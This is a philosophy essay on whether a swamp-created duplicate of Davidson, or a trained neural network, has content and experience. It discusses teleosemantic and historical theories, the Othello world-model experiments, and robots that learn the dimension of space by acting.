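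Lalor argues that the duplicate's states acquire standards as soon as there is a reason why they persist. Suppose a fly is buzzing around the duplicate, and the duplicate starts to wave its hand. It keeps waving only because it keeps receiving signals from the fly. This feedback reinforces the states that control its hand, so Lalor holds that they are now about the fly. If the duplicate faces a tree, its brain could begin to represent edges "within a few saccades" (quick eye movements), because the match between its cells' activity and the edges favours keeping those cells in use. Lalor compares the duplicate to someone who manages to ride a bicycle on the first attempt.

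If Lalor is right, historical theorists need to deny the duplicate content only for a moment. But it is doubtful that feedback could give it content so quickly. Selection explains why frogs have their signal, since frogs without it left fewer offspring. After a few eye movements, the duplicate's brain would have kept nearly all the same cells and connections even if they had failed to match the edges, so the match doesn't yet explain why they are still there. Lalor also reports that Millikan and Karen Neander deny that the duplicate could learn at all. In their view, learning builds on perceptual abilities that evolution provided, so without these the duplicate can only do something that resembles learning.

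### From thought to feeling

One way to make historical theories of content easier to accept is to talk as if the duplicate had contents. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* points out that the duplicate's brain happens to match its surroundings much as Davidson's did. We could therefore say that it opened a door because it expected to see Davidson's mother, even if strictly speaking it expected nothing. This would serve most of the purposes for which we ascribe beliefs. But we can't treat pain this way, because whether the duplicate's foot hurts when it treads on a thorn doesn't depend on how we choose to describe it.

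Theorists who think content depends on history can separate the question of whether the duplicate represents anything from the question of whether it feels anything. Papineau takes sensory experiences to be intrinsic to the subject, so he can deny that the duplicate represents the thorn while allowing that it feels something. Lalor leaves open whether a creature without content could be conscious.

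In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske holds that what an experience is like consists entirely in the properties it represents things as having, so he can't separate how an experience feels from what it represents. A person who hallucinates a pink rat is aware of pinkness and a rat shape, but nothing in the room or in her brain need be pink or rat-shaped. Dretske compares her experience, which represents a pink rat, to a broken speedometer that represents a car as going at 100 miles per hour when nothing is moving at that speed.

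The speedometer represents speed because people gave it that job, so Dretske needs another explanation of how brains represent things. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, explains that Dretske appeals to evolution. On his view, a brain state represents red if it has the biological function of tracking red, and it is conscious if it is also available to the rest of the mind in a certain way. The duplicate's states have no biological functions, so they represent nothing. The duplicate therefore has no visual experience, although its eyes and brain respond to a tomato exactly as Davidson's would have.

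Dretske accepts that biologically identical organisms with different histories can have different experiences. He denies that this conflicts with materialism, since two physically indistinguishable photographs can be of different people, one of a man and the other of his twin. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* retells another of his examples, in which a whirlwind assembles an exact copy of his Toyota. The needle on the copy's petrol gauge moves as the tank empties, but he says the gauge has no function and so doesn't represent the level of petrol. Like Dennett's coin detectors, these examples concern only what something represents, since photographs and petrol gauges don't feel anything.

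Michael Tye, who also holds that experience is a kind of representation, once tried to avoid Dretske's conclusion. In 1998 he proposed that the normal conditions for a creature without a design are those in which it is settled and has functioned well for long enough. If the duplicate gets on well in Davidson's town, its states represent whatever they track there. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, objects that this would let changes outside a creature make its states conscious. Suppose a creature has a state that makes it flee from harmless slithery animals. Fleeing wastes energy, so the state doesn't help the creature function well, and on Peters's reading of Tye it represents nothing and isn't conscious. If the animals then caught a disease that was deadly to the creature, the same state would become useful and therefore conscious.

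This objection may be unfair, because Tye required the creature as a whole to function well, not each of its states. A creature that wasted a little energy could still meet that condition. But Tye's proposal implies that the duplicate could start having experiences just because enough time had passed, without any change in how its brain works. Pautz reports that by 2012 Tye had adopted a historical theory similar to Dretske's.

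### What would experience do?

Peters raises a different objection to Dretske and Tye, using real animals instead of an imaginary man. At some point in evolution, a mutation gave an animal the first state that would later count as a representation. Suppose the state responded to predators and made the animal flee. The animal's offspring inherited the state and behaved the same way. On a historical theory, the state represented predators in the offspring but not in the parent, because only the offspring's state had been through selection. If experience is a kind of representation, there must also have been a first time that offspring were conscious and their parent wasn't, though they behaved alike.

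A common reply to Swampman is that a theory of real creatures needn't cover imaginary ones. That reply doesn't work against this example, but the example prompts weaker intuitions than Davidson's story does. Most people would be confident that a duplicate of Davidson feels pain, but they have no clear opinion about whether the first animal to react to shadows felt anything.

Peters's main point is that if the parent and its offspring behave alike, and only the offspring are conscious, then consciousness seems to make no difference to behaviour. Yet surely pain makes someone pull her hand away from a hot plate. The inference from their similar behaviour isn't valid as it stands, because different causes can have the same effect, as when lightning or a match burns down a house. But when Davidson's duplicate touches a hot plate, its hand moves because of the same activity in the same kinds of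 nerves that would move Davidson's. The duplicate lacks only a past, and a past affects the hand only through those nerves.

Dretske could say that history instead explains why those nerves are arranged to move the hand. That may be enough for beliefs, since we often cite their content to explain how someone came to act as she does. But it seems to miss what is important about pain, because we think the pain itself acts on us when we feel it.

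### Functions without a past

If history causes these difficulties, the duplicate's present condition might provide a standard of correctness instead. Nanay and Timothy Schroeder have each proposed such a standard. Nanay's is based on what would contribute to an organism's fitness, and he applies it to the states that guide action. To pick up a cup, a person has to represent its location, size and weight. Her state represents these properties because carrying information about them would contribute to her fitness.

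Schroeder derives functions from regulation, as when the body corrects its temperature. A regulating system registers whether it has reached a certain goal, feeds this information back into itself, and changes what it does to reduce any difference. A state represents prey if some system regulates it so that it corresponds to the presence of prey. On both theories, the duplicate can have content as soon as it forms. (Nanay's version has one complication. He measures fitness partly by an animal's effects on its relatives, and strictly speaking the duplicate has none.)

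Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that ahistorical theories either make content too fragile or make it depend on history after all. These theories require systems in the brain to have certain dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. On Schroeder's theory, for example, the visual system must tend to correct a state that doesn't match the surroundings. Hundertmark asks whether a person's actual body and surroundings determine if she has this disposition.

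If they do, her visual states lose their content whenever the lights go out, because her visual system can no longer correct anything. Yet people can hallucinate or imagine things in complete darkness. Nanay's theory has a similar problem with an animal in a sheltered breeding programme. If nothing the animal does can affect its fitness, the theory implies that the states guiding its movements represent nothing.

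The alternative is to say that darkness merely prevents the disposition from showing itself. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but we still call it soluble because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include cling film. Standard conditions for a visual system would include light and a connection to working eyes. Hundertmark thinks these count as standard because they are part of how the system was designed, in an animal's case by natural selection. He allows that someone might find a way to define standard conditions without referring to the past, but says that defenders of ahistorical theories haven't yet done so.

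This is a serious problem for Nanay's and Schroeder's accounts as general theories of content, but less of one for the claim that the duplicate sees the swamp. In daylight and with working eyes, the duplicate has the required dispositions on either answer. The first answer implies that the duplicate stops representing things at nightfall, but it implies the same about everyone else.

### What the sensorimotor theory implies

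On the sensorimotor theory, whether the duplicate perceives depends on what mastery is. If mastery is a bodily ability, or knowledge that the brain now holds, the duplicate has it from the start. It can walk round a tomato, and its brain will respond to the changing view as Davidson's would have. O'Regan accepts this consequence for a brain that is accidentally in the right state, so he should also accept that the duplicate sees.

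On Myin and Degenaar's definition, attunement comes from a history of interaction, so the duplicate isn't attuned to anything at first. If attunement is necessary for experience, the duplicate starts out seeing nothing, and it is hard to say what could change this. People who wear inverting glasses become attuned to them because practice changes their responses. The duplicate has nothing to correct, since its first step towards the bank already goes as it should. After a week it has a history of interaction, but it was sensitive to how things look as it moves from the start. If a week that changes nothing is enough for attunement, it is hard to see why the duplicate needed it. Otherwise, the duplicate could live for years without seeing, and might begin to see only when it had to adapt to something new, such as a new pair of glasses.

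Theories of content and of experience therefore give very different answers about how long the duplicate would have to wait.

| What a perceiver needs | When the duplicate would begin |
|---|---|
| A present ability or present knowledge | At once |
| Functions based on fitness or regulation | At once, in favourable conditions |
| States that persist because of feedback | Within moments |
| Well-functioning in its surroundings (Tye in 1998) | After a "sufficient period" |
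| Sensitivity acquired through interaction | After some interaction, or only after learning something new |
| Functions from natural selection | Never, though its descendants might |

The second and third rows are about content, not experience, so someone could accept them and still give a different answer about when the duplicate would begin to feel anything.

### How much does the intuition count for?

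*Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal poll of philosophers sympathetic to naturalism, which found that Swampman was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics. The intuition about Swampman may not deserve this influence. Lalor suggests that it comes from a habit that serves us well, since things that look, walk and quack like ducks nearly always are ducks. Swampman would be an extraordinarily improbable exception. Millikan even doubts, half jokingly, that Swampman is possible, because molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when amino acids simply collide, and if Davidson's decay ran in reverse, the creature would also run backwards, with its cells growing younger.

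These reasons for caution concern an extreme case, but the intuition has a more general basis. Many philosophers find it obvious that experience depends only on what happens inside a subject, so that physical duplicates must have the same experiences wherever they are. Dretske called this idea powerful, and Tye called rejecting it "deeply counterintuitive". Pautz, who accepts the idea, thinks both conceded too much. He argues that before learning any science, people looking at a tomato would say that the redness they see is on the tomato, and that seeing it is a relation between them and the tomato. On that view, two people with identical brains could have different experiences because they were looking at different things.

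Pautz suspects that philosophers find the idea obvious because they have long known that changes in experience go with changes in the brain. But this correlation doesn't show which of the two theories is right. When someone looks from a yellow wall to a blue one, her brain state changes, and so does the colour it normally tracks.

Pautz says that surveys are needed to find out whether most people share the philosophers' intuition. He cites 2002 studies by Gerald Winer and his colleagues, which suggest that many people today believe something leaves the eye when we see. That belief fits the view that seeing is a relation to outside things, but it is only indirect evidence, because someone who holds it may never have thought about duplicates.

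Pautz's argument also supports historical theories less than it may seem to. It shows that people might accept differences in experience between duplicates who are looking at different things. But Swampman can look at the same tomato that Davidson would have seen, in the same light. If seeing is a relation to the tomato, nothing in Pautz's description of the ordinary view suggests that Swampman would lack that relation. A theorist who denies that Swampman has experiences must reject the weaker and more plausible idea that duplicates in the same surroundings have the same experiences.

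This idea has some support apart from the story. A woman with a headache seems to know that her head hurts without having to know whether she existed yesterday. If Dretske is right about all experiences, including pains, she has a headache only if her nervous system has the right ancestry. A duplicate that had formed a minute ago would ask for an aspirin and be just as certain that it was in pain, but it would be wrong. Dretske could reply that the woman does have the right ancestry and can know that her head hurts without checking it. This reply may work for beliefs, since people could think about water before they knew what it was made of. It is harder to accept for pain, because anything that feels exactly like a headache seems to be a headache.

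## Does training give a neural network content of its own?

A person can deny that pain depends on the past and still accept a historical theory of content. We can therefore ask whether a neural network has content of its own without settling whether it has experiences.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar question in 1990 about an older kind of AI, which handled symbols such as "zebra" according to written rules. He compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, never to the things the words refer to. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols could mean something to the system itself, not just to the people who interpret them. Harnad proposed connecting the symbols to sensors. Some internal states would copy the shape an object projects onto a sensor, and others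 would respond to the features that distinguish zebras from, say, horses.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), ask the same question about neural networks, which process words and images as vectors, or long lists of numbers. They argue that some networks, including some that have processed only text, have states that are about the world regardless of how anyone interprets them. They don't think Harnad's solution is enough. Linking the vector for "zebra" to the vector for a picture of a zebra only links one representation to another, and doesn't explain what makes the picture's vector about zebras. Links to other words or to a database have the same limitation. They call the connection between a representation and the thing it is about *referential grounding*, and think a network could have it without understanding language or being conscious.

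### What training does

A network usually starts with random weights. The training program feeds it an input, compares the output with a target, and calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this many times with different inputs.

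For an image classifier, the target is the label that a person gave the picture, such as "bottle". For a language model, it is the next word (or part of a word) in a text. If the model gave the actual next word a probability p, the error is

L = −ln p.

Suppose the text reads "The bottle fell off the table and broke". Raising the probability the model assigns to the word "broke" from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the error from about 2.3 to about 0.7. After this first phase, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model on a smaller amount of material to make its answers more useful or accurate.

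Nothing in these formulas refers to bottles. Anyone who claims that networks have content therefore has to explain how adjusting weights to predict words could produce states about anything other than words.

### How text could connect a network to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from teleosemantics:

1. The network's internal states carry information about things in the world, because of causal links to those things.
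2. The states have a history of selection that gives them the function of carrying that information.

Text meets the first condition indirectly, since people write about what they see and do. Writers mention breaking more often after describing a falling bottle than a falling pillow because glass breaks more easily. Even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered".

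Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also rely on indirect links to the things they think about. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because we learned of it from others. One could object that a person who reads about uranium has at least handled other metals, while a language model has never been in contact with anything its text describes. They concede that this complete dependence on other people's contact is a substantial difference, but they argue that the model's states can still carry information because a causal chain, though a long one, connects them to the world.

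This reply requires a fairly weak notion of information. A model trained on novels and mistaken articles would rarely meet Dretske's strict definition of indication, so the reply fits better with theories like Millikan's and Shea's.

### Fine-tuning as selection

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. Suppose a model gives two answers, "mercury" and "zinc", when asked which metal is liquid at room temperature, and judges choose the more accurate one. Fine-tuning then changes the model's weights to make "mercury" more probable. If an internal state carries information about mercury and helps produce the right answer, fine-tuning preserves or strengthens that state's influence. The state then has the function of carrying that information. It can have this function even in a model that often gets things wrong.

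Training may not count as selection, because it repeatedly adjusts a single network instead of breeding many and keeping the best. But on Dretske's and Shea's theories, learning can supply functions without reproduction, and fine-tuning resembles such learning.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that models are already impressive before fine-tuning, so it would be odd if this relatively marginal procedure made the difference between having intentionality and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's impressiveness has little to do with whether its states have content. A frog's visual system does much less than a language model, but its signals can still be wrong. This seems right, although it means content doesn't explain most of what makes these models remarkable.

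A more serious difficulty is that judges reward what they believe to be true. If they wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, fine-tuning will favour the states that help to produce this false answer. A state's history of selection is therefore consistent with its having the function of tracking the facts or of tracking what judges accept, just as the frog's history is consistent with both "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing". The two usually coincide, because judges are usually right about easy questions. Truth and reward would diverge less if training didn't depend on anyone's opinion, for example if a computer ran the programs that a model wrote and rewarded those that worked.

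### The evidence from a board game

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone might give a network content of its own in some domains. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences.

Their main evidence is a network that Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained on the game Othello, in which players place discs on a board and turn over the discs they trap. The network received only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves. In 2023 Neel Nanda and his colleagues found patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to whether a square held the current player's disc, an opponent's disc or nothing. When they altered this activity as if a disc had changed sides, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The activity therefore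 helped determine the network's output as well as matching the board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven language models and reports that all of them learned very similar features of the board's layout. This makes it less likely that the first result was peculiar to one network.

But it is debatable whether Othello counts as the world. The moves fully determine where the discs are, and a computer generated most of the original games by choosing legal moves at random, so they never took place on a physical board. The network's state seems to track a position in a game, which is more than a pattern of words but is not a physical object. Ordinary text also determines much less about the situation it describes. For example, a report that a bottle fell leaves open whether it broke. Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise this difference and claim only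 that prediction might produce content in limited domains.

### Would a camera help?

On this account, a network doesn't need a camera or a body to have content, and neither would be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model which receives images still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. For example, they doubt that the states of the model CLIP are about the world, because its training required only matching pictures with their captions. Similarly, attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states are about if nothing the robot does affects the model's weights, but this argument doesn't cover robots that learn by acting.

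A shorter causal chain connects the still-image classifier to bottles than connects a language model to them, since light from real bottles formed the photographs. Whether the classifier meets the second condition depends on what training selected for. The people who labelled the pictures presumably looked at each one and wrote down what was in it, so they were applying a standard of accuracy, just as the judges of a chatbot's answers do. If those judges can give a chatbot's states the function of tracking the world, the labellers can probably do the same for the classifier, even though one could say that it, like CLIP, learned only to match pictures with labels. CLIP has a weaker claim, because many people who write captions are not trying to say what is in the picture.

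Even then, it is unclear what the classifier's states represent. If nearly all the bottles in its training pictures stood on tables, a state that responds to the combination of bottle and table would have produced mostly correct labels in training. Neander might say that the state represents certain shapes and textures, since those are what the classifier can respond to. On that view, when the classifier labels a plastic bowling pin "bottle", the label is wrong, but its internal state might be correct.

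A text-and-image model usually includes a language model. If the developers freeze the language model's weights and train only a link from images to its vectors, the language model keeps whatever content it had, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view the link adds nothing to its referential grounding. If the developers also fine-tune the whole model to describe pictures accurately, its states could acquire new functions. But if such a model answers that the label on a bottle continues round the back, judges who saw only the photograph couldn't check this, so the answer would still be connected to real labels mostly through what people have written about bottles.

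Images can help a model even if it doesn't need them to have content. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on board images as well as moves. It predicted moves better than models trained on only one kind of input, and its internal representations changed less when the input was altered in irrelevant ways. This shows that a second kind of input improves a model's representations, but it doesn't show that a model with only one kind lacks representations.

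### Statistics instead of meaning

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, offers a different explanation of how these models succeed. Her Functioning Criterion holds that a system understands meaning only if what its states mean helps to explain why it behaves as it does. In her view, language models probably don't meet it. The words that people put near one another are related in meaning, so a model that tracks only where words occur will produce text that makes sense. The text is meaningful because of the people whose habits it reflects. Titus thinks the same explanation applies to models trained on images with captions, and that ChatGPT's fine-tuning probably didn't change this.

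Titus's criterion is about understanding, so a state could fail it and still have content in Coelho Mollo and Millière's more modest sense. But they also require a state's information to play a role in the system's behaviour, so her statistical explanation is a problem for their view too. The Othello experiments are the best reply, because changing the state that stood for a disc affected the legal moves as moving a real disc would have. Titus accepts that experiments on a network's inner workings are a promising way to test such claims, but she found the existing evidence from the language model BERT weak. The Othello result is stronger, but it leaves open how much of a chatbot's behaviour can be explained in the same way.

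*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the related doubt that a model might be just as successful without the referential grounding that is supposed to account for its success. On a historical theory it could be, because success depends on the model's weights and not on how the model got them. Content would then have to explain something else, such as why some of the model's outputs count as mistakes.

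### Borrowed goals

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to the wrong kind of case. A frog goes hungry if its detector responds to shadows, whatever anyone thinks of the detector. Training, by contrast, selects a language model for producing acceptable language, so the model's connection to the world belongs to the people who judge its answers. The difficulty about judges' mistaken beliefs supports this argument, since false answers that nobody notices have no bad effect on the model.

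Cojocariu also argues that grounding is part of the experience of living things, and that no amount of text can supply it. On his view, a cat stalking a mouse is connected with the mouse without language or representations, and a child knows cats from meeting them before she learns the word "cat", which then becomes linked to that experience. This is close to the enactivist position. It may be a good account of how children learn words, but it doesn't refute a theory on which states can have content without any experience. The two sides partly mean different things by "grounding".

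Even if a network's states have functions, those functions may only reflect its designers' goals. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their argument, Wojciech Kryszak compares language models with the controllers that keep ovens and motors at a set level. Engineers tune a controller until it does its job, so its internal states were also selected for guiding successful behaviour. He asks why it should matter that training a network is less predictable.

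One answer is that people can set a goal without deciding what will represent what. A handler may train a dog to bark at the smell of explosives. She chooses the goal, but the dog's brain has to develop a way of responding to the smell, and few people would say the resulting state is about explosives only because she interprets it that way. Similarly, developers choose what to reward when they train a network, but they usually don't know which internal states will result. With a simple controller, by contrast, an engineer may decide in advance what each quantity stands for.

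The comparison is imperfect because the handler uses rewards that the dog already wants. A network wants nothing before training, so its trainers must also decide what counts as success. This is a stronger reason to deny that the network has goals of its own than to deny that its states have content, since Dretske's rat could learn what a tone indicates in an experiment that served only the experimenter's purposes.

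### Reference through a chain of uses

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* instead starts from externalism, the view that a word's reference depends partly on its history and surroundings. On Saul Kripke's account of names, for example, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name, and someone who has never met the child can refer to her because a chain of uses leads back to her. Human speakers usually intend to use a name as others do, but Cappelen and Dever propose removing such specifically human requirements from externalist theories before applying them to machines. If a suitable chain connects "Paris" in a model's output to the city, the word can refer to Paris whether or not anyone fine-tuned the model for accuracy.

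This makes reference much easier to get, but it may apply too widely. A photocopier also passes on names, and nobody would credit it with content of its own. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) notes that inherited histories of use may explain how a model's words are connected to earlier human uses. But models compute with vectors, so we also need to ask what their internal states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition is meant to answer that question.

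Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's "natural history" gives it its reference. For example, English speakers' word "water" refers to H₂O and not to the look-alike XYZ because H₂O figured in the word's history. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that such a history doesn't generally ground what a word refers to. It might explain why "water" refers to one liquid instead of another without explaining what makes it refer at all.

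*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the names a model uses belong to human chains of communication, but argues that its outputs can still be true or false. As its subtitle indicates, it proposes that the outputs refer derivatively, through the intentions behind the model's design. That would explain how the outputs can have content, but it wouldn't give the model original intentionality.

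### Four networks with the same weights

The theories are easier to compare using four networks that are identical down to the last weight. Developers trained the first on text and fine-tuned it for accuracy. An engineer made the second by copying the first one's file. A very patient programmer wrote the weights of the third by hand. The fourth got its weights from a random number generator and matches the others by luck. (This would be extraordinary luck. If a network had only 100 weights and stored each in 16 bits, the chance of a match would be about one in 10⁴⁸².)

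A network's output y depends on its input x and its weights w:

y = f(x, w)

In this formula, the past affects the output only through the weights. All four networks will therefore have the same internal activity and give the same answers to the same questions, provided that any random choices also match. If Nanda and his colleagues had tested an accidental copy of their Othello network, they would have found the same patterns, and altering them would have had the same effects.

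Coelho Mollo and Millière grant content to the trained network but not to the accidental one, which matches the usual verdict of historical theories on Swampman. They argue that the accidental network's states initially have no causal links to the world and no functions, so nothing determines which outputs are mistakes. The lack of causal links is temporary, because a person who types in a question about a bottle connects the network's states to the bottle. The lack of functions is more important and would last until the network had learned something, though they think even brief fine-tuning would begin to supply functions.

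Brief fine-tuning may not be necessary, because a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this kind of learning can also select states for tracking features of the world. If so, the accidental network could gain some content during a conversation, about as quickly as Lalor thinks a duplicate person could. One could make the same objection here, that a few examples hardly explain why the network has the states it has.

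They also consider a network that was only pre-trained but whose weights happen to match those of a fine-tuned one. In their view, this network has only the content that pre-training can supply. Two identical states could therefore differ in content because only one of them resulted from fine-tuning.

The copied network may still have content even though it hasn't learned anything itself. A newborn's heart has never helped anyone to survive, but it has the function of pumping blood because it descends from hearts that helped animals survive by pumping blood. The copy's weights likewise descend from weights that training shaped, and they have their values because the original's states did their job. So there is a good case that a copy inherits its source's functions, even if the engineer copied a whole disc without knowing what was on it. If copies didn't inherit functions, hardly anyone would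 ever use a network with content, because developers normally run many copies of the weights they trained.

This argument depends on treating copying as a kind of descent. A theorist who thinks learned functions belong only to the individual that did the learning could reject it. Biology provides no ordinary example of a learned state passing directly from one individual to another. A puppy, for instance, doesn't inherit its mother's ability to recognise her owner's car. But this seems to be a fact about how animals reproduce, not a reason why learned functions couldn't be inherited if animals could copy their brains.

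The handwritten network is the hardest case, because the answer depends on how the programmer worked. If she tried out different weights and kept those that gave accurate outputs, she did what a training program does, only more slowly. If she worked out in advance what each state would stand for, its function comes from her purposes. Shea allows design to take the place of learning, but what the states stand for then seems to depend on the programmer's thoughts, which makes the network a poor candidate for original intentionality.

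| Theory | Trained | Copied | Written by hand | Set by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes | Yes, if copying passes on functions | Depends on how the programmer chose the weights | Not until it has learned something |
| Cappelen and Dever's causal route | Yes | Yes | Probably, through the programmer's own use of words | Not at first |
| Dennett | Yes, through its use | Yes, through its use | Yes, through its use | Yes, once people use it |
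| A theory based only on present abilities | Same answer for all four | Same | Same | Same |

Dennett's row follows from his verdict on the coin detectors, and he would not count any of this as original intentionality. Titus's criterion also gives the same answer for all four networks, because it concerns how a system works. None of the four would be attuned in Myin and Degenaar's sense, since even the trained network has never moved.

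Talking to the networks can't settle which theory is right. When asked how it knows about uranium, each might output that it learned from a large collection of texts. This is false for the accidental network, if its outputs can be true or false at all, but nothing in the conversation would reveal that. Unlike with Swampman, people may also have no strong intuition that the accidental network must be thinking. That makes the example less damaging to historical theories, but it doesn't support them.

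### What the content might be, and what has it

If networks do have content, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that it could be partly or wholly alien to human concepts, because training rewards different things from those that shaped human minds. The Othello network is a mild example. A person would probably describe the discs as black or white, but the network's simplest code distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Researchers could recognise this code because they know the game. A state that tracks some regularity useful for predicting text might correspond to no word in any language, and even the researchers who found it would struggle to say what it represents.

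It can also be unclear whether the content belongs to a whole system or to one of its parts. Many current systems combine a language model with a search tool, a stored memory and programs that carry out actions. Suppose one of these systems looks up a train, saves the departure time in a file and later sends its user a reminder. The representation of the time could belong to the language model, to the file or to the whole system. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that different components may have content for different reasons. Here, training shaped the language model, a programmer wrote the search tool, and the system created the file when it saved the time. There may therefore be no single answer to the question of whether the system as a whole has the right history.

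## What do machines learn by acting on the world?

A robot can learn how its input changes when it moves, but a network that learns from text or labelled pictures can't, because it doesn't move. To see how much a machine could learn by moving, O'Regan and his colleagues imagined one that starts with no information about what its sensors measure, what its motors move, or even whether there is any space around it. It is in the same position as the engineers in the underwater vessel after the sea monster has mixed up the cables.

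### Discovering space

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, used a simulated organism to show that such a machine could still work out the dimension of the physical space around it. Strictly, it finds the number of independent ways a rigid object can shift or turn in that space, which is one on a line and six in three-dimensional space.

The idea comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who suggested that perceivers learn about space through the changes they can cancel by moving. If a red ball in front of a woman moves a metre farther away, its image on her retina changes, but she can restore the old image by walking a metre in the same direction. If the ball turns blue, she can't restore the old image by moving.

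An invented example shows how a machine could count these changes. An eye slides along a rail and can widen its pupil. A lamp facing it slides along a parallel rail and can change colour.

- If only the eye acts, its input can vary in two independent ways, through sliding and through the pupil, so m = 2.
- If only the lamp changes, the input can vary in two ways, through the lamp's position and its colour, so e = 2.
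- If both change, one might expect four ways. But moving the lamp a centimetre to the right has the same effect on the input as moving the eye a centimetre to the left, so there are only three, and b = 3.

The number of independent changes that the eye can cancel is therefore

d = e + m − b = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1,

which is the single dimension of the rail. To measure e, the machine keeps its motor commands constant and records how its input varies. To measure m, it moves while its surroundings stay still. It needn't know what any signal stands for, because scrambling the signals doesn't alter how many independent ways they vary. A machine that can't move has m = 0 and b = e, so for it d is always 0.

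Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, applied the method to a simulated rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. They mixed its signals at random into 300 inputs and controlled it through 300 equally scrambled outputs. The algorithm found 14 ways the head's own actions could change the input, 27 ways the nine lights around it could, and 35 for both together. This gave 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number for three-dimensional space. The algorithm could then move the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands had moved its parts in an uncoordinated way.

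What such a machine finds depends on what it can do. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could turn but not change place. The correct answer for this head was 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. The original method worked well when movements were no larger than a millionth of a degree, but became less accurate as they grew. An alternative method that allows larger movements never found the correct m or b when first tried, so the researchers changed how the agent explored to spread its data more evenly.

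The method also counts changes that aren't spatial. If the lamp in the example could dim as well, the eye could cancel the dimming by widening its pupil, and d would be 2 although the rail still has one dimension. In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), Terekhov and O'Regan accept a similar consequence. They describe an agent with one light sensor that a muscle slides from side to side. The agent knows only the muscle's readings, which might be 1, 2, 4 and 7 at four equally spaced places. If the scene shifts by one place, whatever the agent used to find at readings 1, 2 and 4 is now at 2, 4 and 7. It can record this as a set of pairs,

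1 → 2, 2 → 4, 4 → 7.

Any other scene that shifts by the same amount gives the same pairs, so the pairs describe the shift rather than the scene. In a simulation with a more complex agent, the same pairs worked for circles, squares, triangles and stars.

Terekhov and O'Regan then describe an agent that lives in a world of sounds and builds the same kind of pairs for changes in pitch. They conclude that an agent could develop a notion of space even if there were no space. If two agents had exactly the same pairs, but one dealt with places and the other with pitches, nothing inside the agents would determine whether the pairs were about places or pitches. The agents' pasts could determine this intentional content, but so could their present surroundings.

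### Predicting what an action will do

Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel built robots that learn contingencies as probabilities. Their model estimates how likely each sensor reading is, given the robot's latest action and its recent sequence of actions and readings. It learns essentially by counting. If driving forward after a certain sequence has led to a bump eight times out of ten, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to a bump. In a simulation, an agent using this model came to follow an object, and a real robot used the model to recognise objects. The robot needs no picture of the object, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly as the model includes more of the past.

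Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, give their agent less information. It has a 10 × 10 pixel camera facing a picture on the ceiling, but the agent isn't told how the pixels are arranged. It can only test whether two brightness values are equal. It has seven actions: staying still, moving one pixel in any of four directions, and making a quarter turn either way. It has to predict what each action will do to its input.

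For each action a, the agent keeps a table M with a row and a column for every pixel. Every entry starts at 1, which means that after the action any pixel might show what any other pixel showed before. If s is the input before the action and s′ the input after it, the rule is:

M(i, j) stays at 1 only if s′(j) = s(i); otherwise it becomes 0 permanently.

Suppose pixel 12 shows a brightness of 80 before a step, and pixels 13 and 57 both show 80 after it. The agent keeps both as possible matches for pixel 12. The next time it takes this step, pixel 57 will probably fail to match, which leaves only pixel 13. In one run the agent needed about seven tries of each action to complete its tables. It learned more slowly in front of low-contrast parts of the picture, such as the sky. The tables can't predict what will appear at the edge of the camera's view when the agent moves, since no pixel covered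 that area before.

The agent can work out how actions combine by multiplying the tables. For example, it can find that a step to the left undoes a step to the right. This is close to the simplest form of the theory Pak describes, in which a list of numbers represents what the agent senses and each action is a matrix that turns one list into the next. Pak notes that this form assumes that only the agent's actions change its input. Godon and colleagues assume this only for the duration of each action. They replaced the whole picture between actions, and the agent still learned.

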